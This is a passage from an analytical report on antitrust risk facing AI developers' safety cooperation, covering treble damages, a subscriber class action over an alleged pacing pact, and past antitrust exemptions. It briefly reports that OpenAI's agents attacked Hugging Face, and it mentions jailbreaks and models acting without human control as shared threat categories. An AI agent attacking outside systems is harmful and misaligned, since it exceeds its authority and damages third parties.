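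A subscriber does not need to own a business to sue, because the Supreme Court held in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) that consumers who pay too much because of an antitrust violation have been injured in their property. But someone with a $20-a-month account might lose only a few dollars from a slowdown, which is too little to justify hiring an economist. Class actions get around this by letting a few people sue for everyone in the same position, and the lawyers' fee usually comes out of the total recovered.

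A judge first has to certify the class, which for a damages claim means finding that the questions its members share outweigh their individual ones. *Tech Antitrust Litigation* (2026), a working paper from the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-side legal group, calls fights over certification "game changers". If the judge refuses to certify the class, the defendants face a few small claims instead of claims from the whole country.

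A&O Shearman's *Private Damages Activity Continues To Escalate Across Key Jurisdictions* cites two cases, over Keurig coffee and industrial chemicals, in which individual price negotiations counted against class certification. Most AI subscribers pay a posted price, so this would be less of an obstacle for them than for large companies that negotiate their own contracts.

Members of a conspiracy are also jointly and severally liable, so a plaintiff can collect the whole award from any one of them. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a customer accused a concrete producer of fixing prices, and the producer wanted its alleged partners to pay part of any award. The Supreme Court unanimously refused, finding no basis for this kind of claim, known as contribution, in the antitrust statutes or in judge-made law. The Court reasoned that Congress had provided for treble damages to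 punish and deter, "not to ameliorate the liability of wrongdoers".

Being the last defendant to settle is risky. Suppose four companies face an award of $300 million after trebling, and three of them settle for $20 million each. The court subtracts those settlements from the trebled award, and the fourth company is liable for the remaining $240 million, even if it made only a tenth of the sales. Defendants can agree in advance to split any award, but a rival can refuse to sign.

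### What plaintiffs need to get started

A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss can demand internal emails and question executives under oath. This process, called discovery, is expensive for large companies. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, the Supreme Court worried that the expense would push "cost-conscious defendants to settle even anemic cases". That was one reason the Court required plaintiffs to allege facts in their complaints that plausibly suggest an agreement.

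*Twombly* partly resembles the AI dispute. Telephone and internet subscribers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted a chief executive who had said publicly that competing in a neighbor's territory might make quick money but would not be right. The Court held that the statement and the companies' similar behavior did not plausibly suggest an agreement.

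Public statements can do more damage if they look like an offer to a competitor. In October 2008 AirTran's chief executive told investors that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but would rather follow its bigger rival, Delta, than lead. Within weeks both airlines had announced a $15 fee. Passengers sued in 2009, in a case that began largely with those remarks, and a judge let it go ahead in 2010. The airlines won in 2017, after about eight years of litigation.

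Recent lawsuits over shared pricing software show that plaintiffs can also fail if they don't allege that the software company's customers agreed with one another. Lawyers call that agreement the rim of a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. Daniel Gladd, a Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, said in a speech that judges dismissed two suits over hotel prices mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged a rim. In December 2024, a Seattle judge allowed a similar suit against Yardi Systems to continue under the per se rule.

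In one version of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, every developer signs with the same auditor. This would have the structure of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the auditor as the hub. The developers would want to argue that there was no rim, meaning no agreement among themselves, but that would be hard if each had signed only because it expected the others to.

### The subscribers' case

The September 18 suit, which Hetzscholdt (2026) calls *Buist v. Anthropic* in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent every other paying subscriber in the United States. They are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

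The plaintiffs allege that the developers made their agreement largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded. Huamani reports that they trace its beginnings to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The signers asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI research. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects such a request, but a judge may still admit it as evidence of what the signers wanted.

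The plaintiffs allege that subscribers get less for the same monthly price if the leading developers improve their models more slowly than competition would have made them. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of companies agreeing among themselves, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

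The plaintiffs also claim to be promoting safety. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control its safety through private agreements. This position fits antitrust law well because the plaintiffs can argue that competition makes companies responsible. The defendants would have to reply that competition makes them less careful, which is close to the defense the Supreme Court rejected in *Professional Engineers*.

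On the public record, though, the plaintiffs have weak evidence of an agreement. Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025* explains that even a tacit agreement requires a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei in public, but neither named a date, a limit on computing power or a model that his company would hold back. Any records of the private safety talks that Lehane described might contain stronger evidence, but the plaintiffs will probably see them only if the case reaches discovery.

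Most of the activity so far has concerned SpaceXAI, which tried to separate itself from the case and invoked an arbitration clause. Koenig (2026) reported that the plaintiffs opposed this on October 27. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* on November 16 that the judge had refused to let the company separate from the case. That appears to be the latest ruling, and it did not decide whether the companies agreed to anything.

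An arbitration clause that requires customers to bring their claims individually can make small claims not worth pursuing. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), merchants showed that proving their antitrust claim could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, while an individual merchant could recover at most $38,549 after trebling. The Supreme Court enforced the clause anyway. If all four developers had enforceable clauses like this, much of the threat from consumer class actions would disappear without any antitrust exemption.

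Courts won't enforce such clauses if customers had no fair chance to notice them. In a separate suit about automatic renewals of Grok subscriptions, a judge in the same district refused on October 22 to send the claims to arbitration. She found that the notice on the sign-up page was not conspicuous enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026).

A filed complaint is weak evidence that the developers broke the law, because plaintiffs can file one without a judge's approval, but it is much better evidence of the risk of being sued. The plaintiffs found lawyers within a week, even though they had no signed pact or government investigation to build on. Antitrust suits are fairly uncommon. Mucchetti, Oliver and Lavery (2026), in *Antitrust Litigation Report*, counted about 664 federal cases filed in 2025, down from 790 the year before. But famous companies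 with millions of paying customers are natural targets, and their general counsels would now be unwise to assume that a joint slowdown would go unchallenged.

This still provides little evidence about milder forms of cooperation, such as sharing attack data or testing one another's models. The alleged pact is about slowing down, and none of the press accounts describes a claim that the companies broke the law by doing either of those things.

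### An illustrative estimate of the cost

The following figures are invented to show how the risk works. Suppose 100 million people each pay $20 a month for an AI service, and a six-month slowdown costs them 5% of the value of what they bought. They spend $12 billion over the six months, so they lose $600 million, or $6 each. Trebling raises the award to $1.8 billion. If the developers have a 5% chance of losing, the expected award is $90 million before legal costs.

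That result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Customers' loss | After trebling | Chance of losing | Expected award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $600 million | $1.8 billion | 5% | $90 million |
| Stronger defense | $600 million | $1.8 billion | 1% | $18 million |
| Written agreement to slow down | $600 million | $1.8 billion | 30% | $540 million |
| Slowdown costs 0.5% of value | $60 million | $180 million | 5% | $9 million |
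| Slowdown lasts a year and costs 10% of value | $2.4 billion | $7.2 billion | 5% | $360 million |
| Arbitration clauses leave only 10 million people in the class | $60 million | $180 million | 5% | $9 million |

A company as large as Google can bear an expected cost of $9 million or even $90 million if it really wants the agreement. A written pact looks much worse because it gives plaintiffs direct evidence of an agreement they would otherwise have to infer, and because it would probably cause a longer and more noticeable delay.

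A 5% chance of losing $1.8 billion is an expected loss of $90 million, but that average doesn't capture the risk executives take when they approve a project. Their company will probably pay only legal fees, with a small chance of a loss that could threaten a smaller developer or spoil a sale of shares. Under joint liability, each developer could have to pay the whole amount, including damages on subscriptions its rivals sold. A developer with few subscribers may therefore fear an agreement more than Google does.

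The same arithmetic explains why companies settle cases they expect to win. If the developers in the starting example would spend another $30 million on lawyers, they could pay up to $120 million to end the case and be no worse off on average. Each would also have a reason to settle early, because if the other three settled for $40 million each, the last company would face $1.68 billion in damages if it lost.

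Real settlements can be far larger. Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* describes a $2.8 billion settlement for former college athletes, approved by a judge in the district where the AI subscribers sued. The settlement was this large even though the National Collegiate Athletic Association had openly restricted how athletes could earn money from their names and images, and had long defended its limits as necessary to amateur sport. But those restrictions lasted for years and cost identifiable people income, unlike a six-month delay to a chatbot.

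When safety work takes nothing away from customers, there are no damages to triple. If two developers share details of an attack and each releases its next model on schedule, their subscribers have lost nothing, and the only remaining expense is getting a bad case dismissed. Treble damages are therefore a poor reason to refuse to exchange attack data, though they are a plausible reason to avoid a pacing agreement.

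### Why subscribers would struggle to prove a loss

To calculate damages, the subscribers' economist would have to estimate which models the developers would have released without the agreement and when, how good those models would have been, and how much more an ordinary customer would have valued them. Damages from price-fixing are usually easier to estimate, because victims can compare the price they paid with prices before the cartel or in another city.

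A slowdown can also have several causes. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that OpenAI paused some of its training and slowed other development after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, weeks before the alleged agreement. Anthropic later delayed its flagship model, a decision it says it made alone. Subscribers cannot recover damages for delays that the developers would have chosen separately.

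In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled for a related reason that a group of cable television subscribers could not sue as a class. Their expert had calculated the combined effect of four alleged wrongs without separating out the effect of the only one that remained in the case. AI subscribers would need a calculation that separated the pact's effect from those of safety incidents, chip shortages and ordinary engineering delays.

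The defendants could add that nobody's subscription got worse. A customer who paid for a month of Claude in October received the models Anthropic offered that month, and could cancel in November. They could also argue that some customers benefited, for example from a more reliable model after longer testing. The subscribers would answer that people buy subscriptions partly for steady improvements, and that canceling does not help much if every good alternative is slowing down too.

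Even a jury verdict may not last. A jury awarded $4.7 billion against the National Football League's teams over the way they sold broadcasts of out-of-town games, but the trial judge threw out the verdict because of how the jury calculated the damages. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) says the institute, which favors strong enforcement, asked an appeals court to restore the verdict. In the institute's view, the judge was too demanding and let defendants profit from uncertainty that their own illegal conduct had created.

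The institute has a point about the law, since courts have long accepted a reasonable estimate of damages once plaintiffs prove that a violation caused them some loss. Plaintiffs can also win large awards at trial. *AAI Urges Ninth Circuit Not to Second Guess Jury Verdicts* (2026) defends about half a billion dollars in treble damages against the medical device maker Biosense Webster. But the plaintiff in that case was a single competing business, which could point to its own lost sales.

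A pacing agreement is legally risky even when damages are hard to prove. Another part of the Clayton Act lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction against a threatened loss without proving a dollar amount, and recover attorney's fees if they win. A court could therefore end the pause and leave a developer's rivals free to race ahead, even if the developer paid no damages.

### Do treble damages deter lawful projects?

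Economists usually justify treble damages on the grounds that cartels are hard to catch. Suppose a secret cartel takes $100 million from its customers and has a one-in-three chance of being caught. If it had to repay only that amount, its expected penalty would be about $33 million, and it would still expect to profit. Trebling raises the expected penalty to $100 million.

An open agreement to slow down does not fit this argument well. Developers would want the public, the government and one another to know about it, so nobody would need a reward for uncovering it. Trebling damages might then stop an agreement whose benefits were greater than the harm to customers. It could still be justified if plaintiffs often failed to prove losses they had actually suffered, which seems likely for delayed AI models. The theory therefore gives some support to the view that treble damages go too far here,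 but it does not settle the question.

There is decent evidence that private suits deter illegal agreements. In a 1981 study, Michael Block, Frederick Nold and Joseph Sidak compared bakers' markups on bread in American cities with the level of federal antitrust enforcement. Markups fell when the Justice Department had more resources or had recently brought a price-fixing case. Federal penalties were small at the time, so the researchers concluded that bakers mainly feared the private class actions that tended to follow a government case. The study covered one product and an old set of penalties, and it concerned conduct that nobody defends as lawful.

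Other researchers think the threat is still too weak. John Connor and Robert Lande (2015) compared what victims recovered in 71 finished cartel cases with estimates of what the cartels had overcharged them. The median recovery was 37% of the overcharge. Victims recovered their full loss or more in only 14 cases, and rarely got close to triple that loss. Defendants usually settle, and they settle for less because the plaintiffs might have lost in court. The overcharge estimates are uncertain, but they would have to be badly wrong for the typical recovery to amount to treble damages.

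Lande also examined 60 large private cases with Joshua Davis and found that plaintiffs had recovered at least $33.8 billion. In a related paper, they argued that the familiar criticisms of private suits are "exaggerated beyond recognition", according to PYMNTS's *US*. Their sample consisted of successful cases, so it can show that private suits return a lot of money to victims, but not how many weak suits companies paid to settle or how many useful projects they dropped for fear of being sued.

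Lancieri (2025), in *Rethinking the Key Role of Private Antitrust Enforcement*, coded all 474 of the Supreme Court's antitrust decisions over 130 years and found that almost every decision that significantly changed the law after the mid-1970s came from a private case. Justices who thought private plaintiffs were bringing too many misguided claims used those cases to narrow antitrust law for everyone, including the government. Lancieri would keep treble damages but have judges screen out bad claims early.

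Lancieri sees private suits as partial insurance against periods when the government is reluctant to enforce the law. But developers can take some reassurance from his history, in which the Supreme Court worried about weak private suits and made them harder to bring. The subscribers suing over the alleged slowdown now have to meet the requirements it set.

The opposite worry, that the law frightens companies away from useful cooperation, rests more on reasoning than on measurement. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), a criminal case, the Supreme Court warned that overly cautious businesspeople might avoid beneficial conduct close to the legal line. Abbott and Felstead make similar arguments about joint projects. Congress acted on this concern when it limited damages against registered research ventures to the actual loss.

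The Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress created to review the law, asked for evidence and reported in 2007 that nobody had presented it with actual cases or evidence of systematic over-deterrence. It recommended keeping treble damages. But it considered the rule in *Texas Industries* unfair, and recommended letting defendants who do not settle claim contribution from one another and deduct a settling company's fair share of the liability from the award. Congress did not adopt the proposal.

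The commission found no examples, which weakens the over-deterrence argument, but companies rarely publicize projects they abandoned on legal advice. Researchers can count cartels that went to court far more easily than meetings that never took place. A good study would compare what happened to similar proposed projects before and after a change in damages. None of the research described here did that, so it can't show what percentage of lawful safety projects treble damages prevent.

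Both sides could also be right. A cartel operates in secret and its members expect large profits, so they may accept the risk of a settlement that costs less than they gained. A safety project is usually public, and most of its benefits go to people outside the companies, so a penalty too small to stop a cartel could easily stop the project. Connor and Lande's finding that cartels pay less than they gain therefore does not show that developers have nothing to fear.

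The developers' conduct since September is the closest thing to a direct test of deterrence. Even after the lawsuit, AI companies sought an exemption, and Anthropic announced its own delay and called for legislation. None of these steps requires one developer to promise another that it will slow down. A company worried about treble damages would choose steps like these, but so would a company that did not trust its rivals to keep such a promise.

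## Whether past antitrust protections increased cooperation

If antitrust law keeps rivals from cooperating, they should cooperate more once Congress relaxes it. Congress has relaxed it for joint research, television standards, cyber threat data and college financial aid. Other things changed at the same time in each case, so none isolates the effect of relaxing the law, but together they give some idea of how organizations respond to antitrust protection.

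### Joint research after 1984

In the early 1980s, members of Congress worried that American industry was falling behind. A 1983 House report said the US share of the world's new technology had dropped from about 75% to about 50% in a decade and might soon fall to 30%. Another House report, in April 1984, said foreign competitors had already learned that joint research avoids duplicated effort and makes better use of scarce technical staff.

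That October Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, the original version of the law that requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason. Companies can also limit their liability to actual damages if, within 90 days of signing an agreement, they tell the Justice Department and the FTC who is taking part and what the venture is for. The government publishes these notices. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993 and to standards organizations in 2004.

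*Collaborative R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that American companies formed 575 research ventures from 1985 through 1994. The number of new filings under the act rose almost every year until 1995, then fell steeply, even though the act's protection had not weakened and Congress had recently widened it.

In *An Econometric Analysis of Trends in Research Joint Venture Activity*, Link, Paton and Siegel (2001) looked for the reasons behind changes in monthly filings of research joint ventures from March 1985 to December 1998. They found that companies filed more ventures when the US trade balance in advanced technology worsened. Companies may have looked for partners because foreign competition was hurting them, and they may also have expected the government to be more lenient at such times.

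The researchers then tested whether the pattern had changed at some point, using a method that did not require them to choose the date in advance. They had three events in mind:

- The Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program, which gave grants for early-stage research, made its first awards in March 1991.
- Bill Clinton won the presidency in November 1992, which might have led companies to expect stricter antitrust enforcement and seek protection from it.
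- Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993.

The change came in December 1991, so only the grants could explain it. The grant program's budget later fell from $512 million in 1995 to $212 million in 1998, while filings were also falling. American companies' share of world high-technology markets also rose, from 29.2% in 1994 to 37.5% in 1998.

Grants and foreign competition therefore seem to explain the rises and falls in filings better than changes in antitrust protection do. The evidence that grants mattered is based on timing, and another event in 1991 could have had the same effect. The study also cannot show how much the original act achieved, because its data begin after the act passed.

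The legal risk was already falling before 1984. The Justice Department had been hostile to joint research through much of the 1960s and 1970s, but softened its position in guidelines issued in 1980. In 1982 a group of American computer and chip companies set up a large research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, without waiting for Congress to act.

### Did the act create ventures or register them?

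The Federal Register, where the government publishes the notices, listed 7 research ventures in January 1985, 22 in February, and about five a month for the next several years. Link and his colleagues concluded that the February notices were mostly a backlog of older collaborations, and they left both months out of their analysis. The act gave existing ventures until January 9, 1985 to file, which supports their conclusion. At least some of the first companies to register had started cooperating before they were protected.

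Counting registrations creates a selection problem, because the companies that register are the ones that want to cooperate, and many of them would have done so anyway. Suppose companies would have started 80 ventures without the act, and the act persuades them to start another 10. If all 90 register, the government will have 90 filings, but only 10 of those ventures will exist because of the act.

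Filings can also miss cooperation that the act made possible. A company might consider the rule of reason enough protection and choose not to file, because a notice would tell competitors who its partners are and what they are working on. Link and colleagues point out that registering a venture is a separate decision from forming one. Economists had not looked at why companies file. They had mostly studied when joint research benefits society, a literature that John Hagedoorn, Albert Link and Nicholas Vonortas reviewed in 2000.

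A convincing study would count ventures before and after the act, whether or not they registered. It would then compare companies that had a lot to fear from antitrust law, such as direct rivals, with companies that usually had little to fear, such as a manufacturer working with its own supplier.

Suppose ventures between rivals rose from 20 a year to 36 after the act, while ventures between manufacturers and suppliers rose from 20 to 30. Whatever caused the second increase, such as cheaper computers or new grants, probably also caused about 10 of the 16 extra ventures between rivals, leaving about 6 that the act could have caused. The comparison would be fair only if both groups had similar access to grants and faced similar foreign competition.

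More joint ventures would not necessarily be beneficial either. *The Welfare Effects of the National Cooperative Research Act (NCRA) of 1984* (Liu, O'Reilly‐Allen and Zantout, 2007) notes that companies can use joint ventures to save money or to control output and raise prices, and that economic theory does not show which to expect.

### Television violence

The National Association of Broadcasters once ran a code of standards for American broadcasters. The Justice Department sued over the code's advertising rules, arguing that they restricted the supply of commercial time and so raised its price. In 1982 a federal judge held that one of the rules, a ban on advertising two or more products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds, was illegal per se.

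The case did not concern violence, but it left broadcasters wary of agreeing on any standards. In August 1989, the House voted 399 to 18 to let them discuss violence. The Los Angeles Times' *First Off* (1989) reported that such discussions would otherwise violate the Sherman Act and that the same law had ended the old code.

The Television Program Improvement Act gave the industry three years, starting on December 1, 1990, to develop and distribute voluntary guidelines on violence. It did not protect any agreement that resulted in a boycott.

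Broadcasters were slow to use the exemption. ABC, CBS and NBC issued joint standards in December 1992, two years into the three-year period. The Association of Independent Television Stations, which had about 100 members, adopted its own guidelines in June 1993, six months before the exemption expired. By then congressional committees were holding hearings on television violence, and members of Congress were threatening to regulate it. The exemption allowed the broadcasters to agree on standards, but the threat of regulation probably had more influence on when they did so.

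The independent stations' guidelines were mild. Under them, programs should show violence only when the story needed it, not glamorize it, and take special care with children. They also included suggested wording for on-air warnings. Each station still chose its own programs. The association reported that all its members and 53 other stations had either adopted the guidelines or had similar policies, and that stations had begun to reschedule programs and broadcast warnings.

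Two weeks before the exemption expired, the association asked the Justice Department whether its stations could continue their program without it. Less than ten weeks later, in the Department of Justice's *Response To The Association Of Independent Television Stations, Inc.'s Request* (1994), the head of the Antitrust Division wrote that she had no present intention of challenging the program. She thought both the existing guidelines and the new plans, which included joint antiviolence messages, were unlikely to harm competition. She also distinguished them from the advertising rules in the 1982 case.

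So the department thought the stations could lawfully cooperate without the exemption in the same ways they had with it. The exemption may still have helped by removing a mistaken fear, but a letter like this one in 1990 might have worked as well. The stations were willing to continue after 1993, but they may still have worried about antitrust, since the letter had replaced the exemption as their protection. They were also still under political pressure. In October 1993 Attorney General Janet Reno had told senators that the government should step in if the industry did not act.

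In the letter, the department also compared the guidelines to reasonable safety standards, which "reduce consumer risk and thereby increase the demand" for an industry's products. AI developers could cite the letter in defense of voluntary warnings or minimum safeguards. They would have more trouble using it to defend a pause, because the department stressed that the stations' program was voluntary and that each station made its own decisions.

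### Cyber threat sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further than the reassurance the antitrust agencies had given in 2014. It exempts companies from antitrust law when they share technical signs of an attack, or defenses against one, for cybersecurity purposes. It also protects them from other kinds of liability, so the effect of the antitrust exemption alone is hard to isolate.

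The act required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a system for exchanging this information. The department's cybersecurity agency launched a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report from the department's inspector general, gives its record:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defenses shared |
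|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | Not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants from outside the federal government more than tripled in four years, then fell by about two-thirds. The same legal protection was in force throughout, so something else must have caused most of the change. The inspector general blamed the agency for not doing enough to recruit new participants.

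Single participants caused the biggest swings in volume. In 2022 the total collapsed because one federal participant that had been contributing about 9 million items stopped sharing. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the participant had unspecified security concerns. The 2024 recovery came mainly from one private cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants.

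Volume is also a poor measure of useful cooperation. DHS OIG (2022) found that the agency made limited progress in improving the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, while participation was rising.

These figures also don't measure whether competitors share information with one another, which is what matters most for AI. Companies can use the government's service without dealing directly with a rival, and they can warn rivals without using the service. Nobody has a comparable count from before the act, so the table cannot show whether the exemption increased sharing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in July 2025 that how agencies had carried out the act had helped, according to Bright Defense's *CISA 2015 Faces September 30 Expiration*. But it was judging the whole program, including its procedures and privacy rules, not antitrust.

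### When the cyber protection lapsed

The law expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress restored it on November 12. If companies had been sharing only because of the protection, sharing should have fallen sharply during those six weeks. BISI's *Expiry of the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Law (CISA)* relayed an estimate that it could fall by 80%.

About a month into the lapse, Nick Andersen, who ran the agency's cybersecurity division, told reporters that sharing between industry and the government was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) also says the lapse seems to have had a limited effect.

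This is weak evidence against the idea that threat sharing depends on a statute. Andersen gave no figures in those remarks, and he credited the steadiness to his own agency's reputation. Companies already had working arrangements and could expect Congress to renew a popular law soon. Sharing also remained legal during the lapse, though without the act's protection, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) advised. Companies could still rely on the agencies' 2014 statement as well.

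The law lapsed again for a few days at the end of January 2026. Congress renewed it on February 3 and applied the renewal retroactively to the previous September, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), so companies that had kept sharing information were protected after all. Any future lapse would be an even weaker test of whether the protection increases sharing, because lawyers may now expect Congress to renew it retroactively again.

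Industry groups still care a great deal about the law. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that in July several associations warned House leaders that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, would be "fundamentally at risk" without the law. Congress then passed another short extension, until December 11, 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other companies want an extension through 2035.

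Such hard lobbying suggests that companies value the protection. But they may value it mainly because it makes sharing cheaper and reassures their lawyers, and they might share much of the same information without it. They may also care more about protection from other kinds of lawsuits than from antitrust suits.

### College financial aid

The best evidence that an exemption changed behavior comes from universities. For decades, the Ivy League schools and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) met to compare the financial aid they planned to offer students admitted to more than one of the schools. The Justice Department investigated and sued. In a 1991 settlement, the Ivy League schools promised that for ten years they would not make agreements with each other about student aid, including how to calculate what a family could pay.

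Congress passed a temporary exemption in 1992 and replaced it two years later with a longer-lasting one, usually called Section 568. It applied to schools with need-blind admissions, meaning that they admitted students without considering whether they could pay. Wikiwand's *568 Group* lists four things that these schools could agree to do:

- give aid only to students who need it
- use common principles to work out how much a student needs
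- use a common application form
- exchange certain information once about students whom more than one school had admitted, before making any awards.

They could not tell one another how much aid they planned to give a particular student.

Cooperation had stopped when the government sued, but it started again in a narrower form under the exemption. In 1998 some private universities formed the 568 Presidents Group, named after the exemption, and developed a shared method of calculating need. The exemption expired in September 2022, and the group dissolved a few weeks later.

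That pattern suggests that antitrust law was holding the schools back. But the schools were unusually willing to cooperate, since some had done so for decades before the government objected, and limiting aid could save them money. The group's end is also harder to interpret than its beginning, because students had sued the schools in January 2022, while the exemption was still in force.

The exemption's main condition was need-blind admissions. The students claim that many of the 17 schools were not truly need-blind and so had no exemption, according to Midpage's *Henry v. Brown University* (2022). Part of their evidence concerns whether schools favored applicants from wealthy families. In August 2026, the schools told the judge that the students were using this evidence to "dirty" them in front of a jury, according to Law360's *Henry et al v. Brown University et al*.

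The schools asked the judge to rule in their favor without a trial, arguing in part that the exemption protected them, but the judge refused. According to the law firm LCW, the students also claim that schools kept coordinating after the exemption expired.

Ten schools agreed to pay $284 million to settle the lawsuit, and a judge approved the settlements in July 2024, Law360 reports. The students' economist put their losses at $685 million, or more than $2 billion after trebling. In June 2026 the judge certified a class of 74,000 students. Cornell, MIT, Penn, Notre Dame and Georgetown may still win. They had not settled when an appeals court agreed on August 24 to review the certification, according to Yona (2026).

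A lawyer for Penn, writing in Bloomberg Government's *Higher Ed Sector Must Adapt as Antitrust Scrutiny Intensifies*, called the exemption "somewhat illusory". He has an interest in saying so, and the students would reply that the schools broke its conditions. But a developer's lawyer would worry either way, because the schools relied on a federal statute for more than twenty years and are still in court over whether it covered them.

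The purpose test in the Banks–Schiff bill could lead to similar litigation. Plaintiffs would search the companies' emails for commercial motives, much as the students looked for signs that schools cared about family wealth. The test would also depend on what executives were thinking, which is harder to check than whether a school's admissions policy was need-blind. Congress could reduce this danger by choosing conditions that an outsider can check on the day the companies act, such as whether a model failed a named test and whether the pause has an end date.

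### Why a pacing agreement is different

The four records suggest that antitrust protection works best for organizations that already want to cooperate. The college-aid exemption revived a practice that universities had valued for decades. The research act and the television exemption may have encouraged some new cooperation, but grants, foreign competition and political pressure explain much of what happened at least as well. The figures on cyber threat sharing do not show an increase attributable to the antitrust exemption.

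These cases also suggest that protection can take years to have an effect. The television networks needed two years to agree on standards, and the universities formed their group four years after Congress passed Section 568. If Congress exempted AI safety cooperation and developers did not cooperate more within several months, that alone would not prove that antitrust had never been the obstacle.

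A pacing agreement would require more of its members than any of these arrangements did, because developers that agreed to slow down would have to hold back products they could otherwise sell. A company in a research venture can keep its own products and timetable, and Felstead doubts that the research act covers a pause. Television stations were free to ignore the violence guidelines, and a bank that warns other banks about malware gives up very little.

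The college-aid agreement comes closest to an AI slowdown, because it limited something the schools might otherwise have competed over. But the limit could save them money, so each school had a financial reason to join. A slowdown might suit a developer with a comfortable lead, while a developer that is behind would give up its chance to catch up. An exemption removes the legal risk for both but doesn't change their different incentives.

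If Congress passes the Banks–Schiff bill, researchers could run a better test than any of these. The bill's antitrust exemption covers some risks, such as biological weapons, and leaves out others, such as bad medical advice from chatbots. An independent body could start recording now how often developers share information, test one another's models or agree on safeguards for both kinds of risk, then compare the changes after the law takes effect. If cooperation increased about equally on both, the exemption would probably not be the reason. A larger increase on the covered risks would be evidence that antitrust law had limited cooperation, unless those risks had also become more alarming.

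## What AI developers have and have not coordinated on

Frontier developers have worked together on safety since 2023, so their choices can be compared with what each explanation predicts. Any joint project carries some legal risk and requires a company to give up something of commercial value, such as sales, secrets or a lead over its rivals.

If antitrust law were the only obstacle, developers would cooperate wherever the law clearly allowed it, even if doing so hurt their business somewhat, and would avoid legally risky projects even when those would do their business little harm. If commercial motives were the only obstacle, they would take legal risks for projects that did their business little harm or made a profit, and pass up lawful ones that hurt it. If both mattered, they would keep to lawful projects that did their business little harm. Under all three explanations, those projects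 would go ahead and legally risky projects that hurt their business would fail, so neither kind of case can settle the argument.

| | Low commercial cost | High commercial cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low legal risk | Happened: sharing threat data through the Frontier Model Forum (six companies, since March 2025); tests of each other's public models (OpenAI and Anthropic, summer 2025); White House accord on internal controls and audits (six companies, September 29, 2026) | Promised: independent evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI (September 12, 2026). Missing: full sharing of incident reports; prompt sharing of safety methods |
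| Higher legal risk | Happened: joint work against the copying of models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reported April 2026); Project Glasswing, a search for security flaws (Anthropic and more than 40 companies, by April 2026) | Missing: shared stopping thresholds; a pacing agreement; limits on computing power for training; OpenAI's promised help to a rival |

The lower left and upper right cells are informative. On a first reading, they favor the commercial explanation, because developers have done profitable things that carried some legal risk and have mostly not done costly things that were lawful. But sorting actions into cells involves judgment, and "higher" risk is relative. Nothing in the lower left cell is as legally risky as an agreement to delay models.

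Those two cells also contain few cases. Antitrust law is strictest about the things companies compete on, so legal risk and commercial cost tend to rise together. For example, if developers considered 20 projects, perhaps 9 would be cheap and lawful and 9 costly and risky, leaving only 2 that could help distinguish between the explanations.

Outsiders also see only part of what happens, so some projects that seem to be missing may exist in private. Companies like to announce legally safe cooperation and have good reason to keep quiet about anything a plaintiff might use. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been talking with Anthropic and Google for several weeks before Lehane mentioned it.

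### Sharing threats through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

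- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal models or tamper with them
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help build biological weapons, attack computer networks or act without human control.

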